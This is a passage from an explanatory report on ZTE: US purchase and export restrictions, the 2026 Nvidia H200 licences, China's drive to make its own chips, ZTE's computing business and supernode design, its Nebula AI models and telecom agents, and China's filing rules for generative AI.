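The purchasing ban survived as Section 889. Since August 2019, it has barred federal agencies from buying equipment or services that rely on ZTE or Huawei equipment as a substantial or essential component. Since August 2020, it has also barred them from contracting with companies that use such equipment, even if that use is unrelated to the government contract. The second ban reaches further because ordinary suppliers have to check their own offices for equipment such as ZTE routers.

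The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecom networks, also restricted ZTE. In 2020 it barred carriers from spending federal subsidies on ZTE equipment, and in 2022 it stopped approving new ZTE models for sale in the United States. *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech* (Deng, 2026) reports that in late June 2026 the FCC extended the ban to older models, with effect from July. For now, American businesses can keep using ZTE equipment they have already bought.

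Section 889 and the FCC rules restrict buying from ZTE to protect American networks, while export controls restrict selling to it. Press reports sometimes confuse these measures with the export ban. Qualcomm can legally ship processors to ZTE for a phone that the FCC would not approve, and a new export ban on ZTE would not remove its routers from American offices.

The same defence act contained the Export Control Reform Act, which gave BIS a permanent legal basis for its work. BIS relies on it for the AI chip controls, so it links 2018 to the present more directly than anything in the ZTE settlement. It wasn't a reaction to the ZTE ban, though, because its sponsors had introduced the bill two months earlier. It left the president wide discretion over whom to license, which lawmakers are now trying to limit for AI chips. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s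 China Win* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved a bipartisan bill to let Congress review chip exports as it reviews arms sales.

### The H200 licence

The H200 is an Nvidia data-centre chip for training and running large AI models. It is a generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which remain barred from export to China. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025), Trump said in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% surcharge. He also said that he had told Xi about this and that Xi had responded favourably.

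In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began considering each application separately. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) lists three conditions: the sale must not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers, the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported that Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Congress the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation.

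On 14 July 2026 Reuters reported that ZTE Kangxun, one of the two companies named in the 2018 ban, was among the buyers with US approval to purchase Nvidia's H200 chips. The story, which The Standard published as *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase Nvidias H200 chips documents show*, relied on documents and two unnamed sources. It gave no quantity for ZTE and did not mention any delivery to the company.

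The same day, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip in broader negotiations with China". He cited the H200 licences and the absence of any Chinese additions to BIS's Entity List since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS at the Commerce Department, replied that enforcing the existing list was important and that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) also quotes him calling the number trivial.

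Kessler's answer on volume was accurate in July, but it does not address Meeks's main point, because the government can bargain with a licence even if few chips ship under it.

In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved licences for more than 879,000. BIS approved them between December 2025 and May 2026, and they covered Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, accounted for about 31% of the approved chips, though some recipients joined that list only after BIS had licensed them.

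The Commerce Department answered that its January rule imposes significant extra security requirements on applicants, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). BIS added that several agencies take part in licensing decisions. But three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chairman, also described Maginfra as a suspected smuggling front. Reuters had named Maginfra as a licensed buyer alongside ZTE Kangxun. Mast said that if BIS had approved sales to Maginfra, it would be "of tremendous concern".

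Far fewer chips arrived. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August, and Beijing wanted the rest of their allowance kept outside the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. ZTE's licence may therefore have little practical value now.

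Beijing's reluctance also weakens the comparison with 2018. China wanted ZTE's supplies restored, so the US could offer to lift the ban in a negotiation. Allowing H200 sales is harder to see as a concession, because the Chinese government then kept most of the chips out. Nvidia had lobbied for the sales for months, and the US Treasury stood to collect a quarter of their value, which may explain the decision at least as well as diplomacy does.

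Meeks's broader charge is better supported, because the administration has openly traded other controls. In July 2025 Lutnick said that letting Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip, was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. That November the United States suspended for a year a rule extending Entity List restrictions to companies majority-owned by listed ones, as part of a truce in which China suspended its new controls on rare earths. China's chokepoint in these metals gave it something to trade. Nobody has identified a specific Chinese concession in the ZTE case, so the 2025 agreements are better evidence that export controls are negotiable than the ZTE case, which is usually cited as their precedent.

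### China's drive to make its own chips

The analyst Dan Wang argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021 that American restrictions had boosted China's technological ambitions by giving private Chinese companies a reason to buy from domestic suppliers. Nvidia has made a similar case against chip controls. Some accounts date the shift to domestic suppliers to the ZTE ban, and the Chinese reaction in 2018 lends them some support.

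Within days of the ban, *Science and Technology Daily*, a newspaper run by China's science ministry, began a series of 35 articles on technologies that China could not make for itself. The series helped popularise the phrase *ka bozi* (卡脖子), "to seize by the neck", now the usual Chinese term for a chokepoint. By the end of April, Xi had visited a memory-chip factory in Wuhan and compared chips to the human heart. In May he told China's leading scientists that the country could not obtain core technologies by buying or begging for them.

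The policy was older than the ban, however. China set up its national chip fund in 2014 with about RMB139 billion. In 2015 the government's *Made in China 2025* plan called for China to supply 70% of its own core components and materials by 2025. The fund's second round was also planned before the ban. Bloomberg reported on 1 March 2018, six weeks before BIS acted, that the fund was seeking up to RMB200 billion. The round closed in October 2019 at about RMB204 billion, close to the amount originally sought.

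The ban probably had more effect on Chinese companies than on the state budget. Before 2018, a phone maker had little commercial reason to choose a Chinese chip that was worse than an American one, whatever the government wanted. After the ban, it had to consider that it could lose its American supplier overnight. In April 2019, a month before the US added it to the Entity List, Huawei set up an investment company that bought stakes in Chinese chip businesses. ZTE's experience may have been one of the reasons. Even so, China's chip imports grew from about $312 billion in 2018 to more than $430 billion in 2021. Later restrictions make the effect of the ZTE ban still harder to isolate. The state chip fund's largest round, RMB344 billion, came in 2024, after the measures against Huawei and the first AI chip controls.

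James (2026) wrote in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese-made chips had cornered the home market by August 2026. The think tank FDD (2026), which favours tighter controls, argues that allowing China limited access to American chips helps it gain time to switch more fully to its own. Nvidia argues that refusing to sell speeds up the same switch. Both can be partly right, because Beijing can let in enough foreign chips to relieve a shortage while reserving most of the market for Chinese ones. Beijing limited H200 imports when Washington was willing to allow sales, so China's drive for self-reliance no longer depends on a new American ban.

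## ZTE's AI chips, servers and Nebula models

More than a third of ZTE's revenue now comes from computing equipment, much of it servers built around other companies' chips. Xu Ziyang has been president throughout this change. ZTE appointed him in July 2018 (Converge Digest, *ZTE names XU Ziyang as new president*, 2018), a month after its settlement with BIS required it to dismiss its senior executives. In 2026 he was still president, and Fang Rong chaired the board.

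### From networks to computing

ZTE used to call its strategy "full connectivity". It now calls the strategy "connectivity + computing" and aims to lead in both fields, according to 环球网's *2026中兴通讯中国生态合作伙伴大会* (2026), a report on its conference for business partners. ZTE was already using the new phrase in June 2025, when IEEE ComSoc's *ZTE's AI infrastructure and AI-powered terminals revealed at MWC Shanghai* (2025) covered its products at a trade show.

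The main reason for the change is that ZTE's biggest customers are spending less on networks. China's three large carriers have mostly finished building their 5G networks. Their combined capital spending peaked at about RMB353 billion in 2023, and they planned about RMB260 billion for 2026, according to 王 (2026), in *从通信设备到AI算力，中兴通讯2026年前三季度实现营收1168亿元*. But each carrier raised its spending on computing by more than 70% in the first half of 2026. Internet companies are spending on computing too. Alibaba, whose cloud business has worked with ZTE since 2013, said in 2025 that it would spend more than RMB380 billion on cloud and AI hardware over three years.

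In the first nine months of 2026, computing products made up 38% of ZTE's revenue of RMB116.8 billion, or about RMB44 billion, according to C114通信网's *中兴通讯："连接+算力"驱动增长* (2026). In all of 2025 they made up 24.6%, or about RMB33 billion. ZTE says computing revenue grew by more than 70% from the same months of 2025. That means an increase of at least RMB18 billion. Total revenue rose by RMB16 billion, so revenue from the rest of the business fell slightly.

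The 38% includes ordinary servers and storage, as well as data-centre equipment such as power supplies and cooling, so it is not a measure of AI sales.

Profits have gone the other way. 东方财富网's *中兴通讯Q3净利大增，算力营收占比提升，毛利仍阶段性承压* (2026) gives the costs from which the margins below follow.

| January to September | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | RMB100.5 billion | RMB116.8 billion |
| Cost of sales | RMB69.8 billion | RMB87.4 billion |
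| Gross profit | RMB30.7 billion | RMB29.4 billion |
| Gross margin | 30.5% | 25.2% |
| Net profit | RMB5.3 billion | RMB4.1 billion |

ZTE's sales rose 16% but its gross profit fell, because a server contains expensive parts from other companies and the firm that assembles it keeps a small share of the price. ZTE's *二〇二六年半年度报告* (2026), the Chinese text of its interim report, gives a gross margin for the first half of 2026 of 38% on sales to carriers and 16% on sales to government and corporate customers, which include most of its internet clients. The carrier margin was about 53% a year earlier. ZTE attributes the fall to a change in product mix, and carriers now buy servers from it as well as network equipment. The margin on government and corporate sales rose from about 8%, so the server business may be getting more profitable as it grows.

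ZTE's net profit rose by 394% in the third quarter of 2026, to RMB1.31 billion, from a very low RMB264 million a year earlier. It was still only about half of what ZTE had earned in the second quarter of 2025. More than half of the RMB1.31 billion came from gains on financial assets. Without one-off items, ZTE went from a loss of RMB225 million in the third quarter of 2025 to a profit of about RMB590 million a year later.

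The computing business also ties up cash. ZTE's inventories grew from RMB47 billion at the end of 2025 to RMB73.6 billion at the end of September 2026, mainly because the company bought more materials. These inventories protect ZTE against shortages, but they would lose value if prices fell or customers delayed their orders.

### What Sanechips designs

Sanechips (中兴微电子) is ZTE's chip-design subsidiary. ZTE registered it in 2003, but it grew out of an in-house design department founded in 1996. A product brochure from ZTE says that it has put more than 150 kinds of chip into production and ships about 200 million a year. An AI data centre needs several kinds of chip, and ZTE's talk of "self-developed computing chips" can blur the differences between them:

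- A processor (CPU) runs the operating system and ordinary programs. Sanechips designs one with 128 cores, called Zhufeng.
- A data-processing unit (DPU) takes over work such as moving data, managing storage and encrypting traffic, which would otherwise slow the processor down. The Sanechips version is called Dinghai (定海).
- A switch chip directs data between machines, or between the accelerators in a cluster. Sanechips designs these too.
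- An accelerator, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does the vast number of multiplications needed to train and run an AI model. Nvidia's H200 is an accelerator.

In describing ZTE's chip business, the interim report lists processors, DPUs, switch chips and chips for optical networks and cars, but no accelerator for training large models. The brochure lists a "high-performance XPU" without defining it, which is weak evidence of a training accelerator because the term can mean almost any kind of processor. ZTE also sells a piece of broadband equipment with a small built-in AI board, which includes an accelerator called a neural processing unit (NPU) and can run modest models. ZTE does not say who designed the NPU, and running a small model at the edge of a network takes far less computing power than training a large one. ZTE therefore probably has no training accelerator on sale, although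 it may be developing one.

Sanechips designs chips but depends on outside factories to make them, so designing its own chips would not protect ZTE from a measure like the one that cut Huawei off from TSMC. ZTE's exposure depends on who makes the chips and with what equipment, and ZTE does not name the factories in its account of the chip business.

### Whose accelerators ZTE uses

ZTE has used both American and Chinese accelerators. Its first flagship GPU server for the Chinese market, the R6900 G5, contained Nvidia's H800, according to TweakTown's *ZTE's first 'flagship GPU server' for China has NVIDIA H800 AI GPUs*. The H800 was one of the reduced-performance chips for China that BIS restricted in 2023.

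Since then ZTE has shown systems with Chinese GPUs. In 2025 it built a cluster with GPUs from Biren, a Shanghai chip company. *AI+数据 双轮驱动*, a ZTE brochure for its office-software agent, lists a version that runs on C500 GPUs from MetaX, another Chinese designer. At the end of June 2026 ZTE held shares worth about RMB65 million in Iluvatar CoreX, a third Chinese GPU company, but this small shareholding does not show that ZTE uses Iluvatar's chips.

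The interim report says ZTE leads the Chinese carrier market in AI servers for the "CUDA-like" ecosystem. CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for programming its GPUs. "CUDA-like" probably refers to Chinese chips that can run similar code with few changes, so the phrase should not be read as evidence of Nvidia sales. ZTE does not publish a breakdown of its servers by accelerator.

ZTE also promotes its use of many suppliers as a selling point, telling customers that they can choose the accelerator and ZTE will build the rest of the system around it. This suits a market in which American chips may become unavailable and no single Chinese chip has replaced them, but it leaves ZTE with the less profitable part of the machine.

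### How a supernode works

A large AI model does not fit on one accelerator, so engineers divide it among many. Each accelerator calculates its part and must then exchange results with the others before the next step can begin. This exchange happens repeatedly during training, and accelerators sit idle while they wait for data.

In a conventional AI server, fast direct links connect the accelerators. Data going to another server has to pass through the network and often the processors, which adds delay, as a Lenovo executive explained in China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). A supernode extends the fast links beyond one server, so dozens or hundreds of accelerators work almost like a single machine.

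ZTE's version, called OEX, holds up to 128 GPUs in one cabinet, where they can exchange data over the fast links. The same number of GPUs would fill 16 conventional eight-GPU servers, and most exchanges between them would have to cross the slower network. OEX's boards plug into each other at right angles, without cables or a shared circuit board (a "backplane") between them. ZTE says this removes points of failure and reduces signal loss. The cabinet can take processors, GPUs and DPUs from different makers, and ZTE promises delivery three to six months after agreeing the specification.

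Cabinets can also be joined into larger clusters over ordinary high-speed networks. The interim report in August gave a limit of 16,000 accelerators, and by October ZTE described clusters of about 100,000. These are design limits, and ZTE did not name a customer running a cluster of either size.

A cabinet's speed depends on which GPUs a customer installs, how quickly they exchange data and how well the software divides the work, so it can't be inferred from the figure of 128 either. The comparison between Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's system showed that a count of chips can mislead. ZTE publishes no speed for a fully equipped OEX cabinet that would allow the same comparison.

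The cluster that ZTE built with Biren's GPUs in 2025 connected them with light instead. According to 环球网's *中兴通讯联合合作伙伴斩获2025世界人工智能大会SAIL奖* (2025), Shanghai INESA, a local technology group, led the project, ZTE supplied the liquid-cooled servers and management software, and Lightelligence supplied the optical switching chips. The switches can change the connections between GPUs to suit a particular model, or bypass a failed machine within seconds. The project won the top award at that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. ZTE mostly contributed engineering and integration, much as it does in its wider server business.

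### How ZTE builds Nebula

Nebula (星云) is ZTE's family of AI models, which the company describes as "1+N+X". The "1" stands for a series of general base models for language, images and combinations of the two. The "N" stands for models adapted to a field, such as telecom networks, software development or industry. The "X" stands for applications built on them, such as a tool for factory managers.

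To make a field model, ZTE continues training a base model on specialist material. *ZTE's Nebula Telecom Large Model* (Zheng, Wang and Fan, 2025) describes the later steps for the telecom version. ZTE first generates worked examples that show the reasoning behind each answer, and people correct them. The model learns from these examples to reason through problems in stages. ZTE then uses reinforcement learning to improve the model's performance on difficult telecom tasks, rewarding it for correct answers to questions whose answers can be checked.

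ZTE then builds agents on top of the model. An agent can call other software and use the results to choose its next step, so it can act on a network as well as answer questions about it. Zheng and colleagues divide repairing a network fault into four stages: detecting alarms, locating the fault, fixing it and checking that the fix worked.

Suppose thousands of people in one district lose their mobile data. Base stations, fibre links and the core network all raise alarms, often in separate systems. Monitoring agents collect the alarms, and the model then generates a list of possible causes, such as a power cut, a broken fibre or a wrong setting on a router. It tests these against a knowledge graph, a database of how devices are connected and how faults spread between them. If the affected base stations have different power supplies but depend on the same router, a power cut becomes unlikely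 and a router fault more likely. The model revises its list, and an agent restores the router's earlier settings. The search continues if another check shows that the alarms haven't stopped or the traffic hasn't returned.

Language models make things up, and the knowledge graph can rule out a proposed cause that is plausible but impossible on the actual network. The graph is only useful if it is current, and carriers change their networks constantly, so ZTE has a language model read logs and update the graph automatically, within fixed rules. That saves manual work, but the model could add errors to the graph, making it less reliable for checking another model's output.

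Zheng and colleagues give no model sizes or test scores, and neither does Zhang (2025), in *Nebula Telecom Large Model Opens a New Chapter in High-Level Autonomous Networks*, a companion article by another ZTE author. They say the system handles faults several times more efficiently but describe no trial to support this.

ZTE has made more specific claims for its software-development model. In 2024 it said that the model generated code at the level of GPT-4, made coding 30% more efficient and raised overall research and development efficiency by 10%. The gap between the two percentages is plausible, since programmers spend much of their time on things other than writing code. The comparison with GPT-4 would mean little now even if it was accurate, because OpenAI released that model in March 2023.

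### DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao

ZTE lets its customers use models other than Nebula. In 2025 it made its network-maintenance system compatible with open models such as those from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The system keeps the base model separate from the agents and network tools, so a carrier can replace the model without rewriting the rest. Zheng and colleagues say this protects against dependence on a single technology.

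ZTE takes the same approach in other products. Its broadband equipment with the built-in AI board can run DeepSeek and smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. Co-Claw, the office agent in the MetaX brochure, is built on the open-source agent OpenClaw, and the brochure pairs it with a Qwen model. ZTE seems to be competing less on the base model than on its knowledge of telecom networks and its ability to sell a complete system. Those skills are probably more useful to a carrier, since good open models are free to download.

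ZTE relies on ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for AI on its phones. Its Nubia NaviX Ultra, which went on sale in 2026, has ByteDance's Doubao assistant built into the operating system. The assistant is meant to carry out tasks across several apps, such as comparing prices and placing an order, while the user watches. ZTE calls the NaviX Ultra the world's first AI agent phone, although its annual report had already used nearly the same description for a phone it launched with partners in 2025.

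### The 2024 filing

In early August 2024, ZTE announced that Nebula's software-development model had passed Guangdong province's filing procedure for generative AI (备案). 环球网's *中兴星云研发大模型通过广东省生成式人工智能服务备案* (2024) presented the result as recognition of the model's technical strength, which overstates what the procedure tests.

China has three procedures with similar names. 广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the city of Guangzhou, explains how they differ.

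| Procedure | What it covers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Recommendation algorithms and similar systems that could influence public opinion | Company details, a self-assessment and a public description of the algorithm |
| Generative AI filing | Generative AI services for the public that could influence opinion | A safety assessment, rules for labelling training data, blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts |
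| Registration (登记) | Public services that call a model already filed, for example through an API | Similar documents, but no safety assessment |

A company may have to complete both an algorithm filing and a generative AI filing for the same service. For the generative AI filing, it applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which examines the documents and tests the model. The application then goes to the national CAC for a second review. If the model passes, the CAC issues a number and adds the service to a public list.

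ZTE's announcement is consistent with the generative AI filing process, with the provincial stage in Guangdong. But it gives no filing number, so it doesn't show which entry on the CAC's national list, if any, is Nebula's.

The CAC has approved many other models, more than 180 in total by August 2024, according to TechNode's *China now has over 180 LLMs approved for general use* (2024). The total reached 302 by the end of that year. By June 2025 it was 439, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025), which also counted 233 registered services built on models already filed.

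A filing shows that a company submitted the required documents and that its model passed the regulator's tests, which concentrate on what the model says to the public. The blocked keywords and test questions are meant to stop the model from producing prohibited content, and do not measure whether its code works or how it compares with GPT-4. The filing is also limited as evidence of safety. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated China's safety standard for these services as *Cybersecurity Technology*, doubted that regulators could enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies were competing so fiercely and updating their models so fast.

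The filing also does not cover the telecom model. 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the CAC's interim rules on generative AI, exempts companies that use the technology without offering it to the public in China. A carrier that uses Nebula only to maintain its own network would be exempt. The version of Nebula that can change settings on a live network may therefore never have needed a filing.
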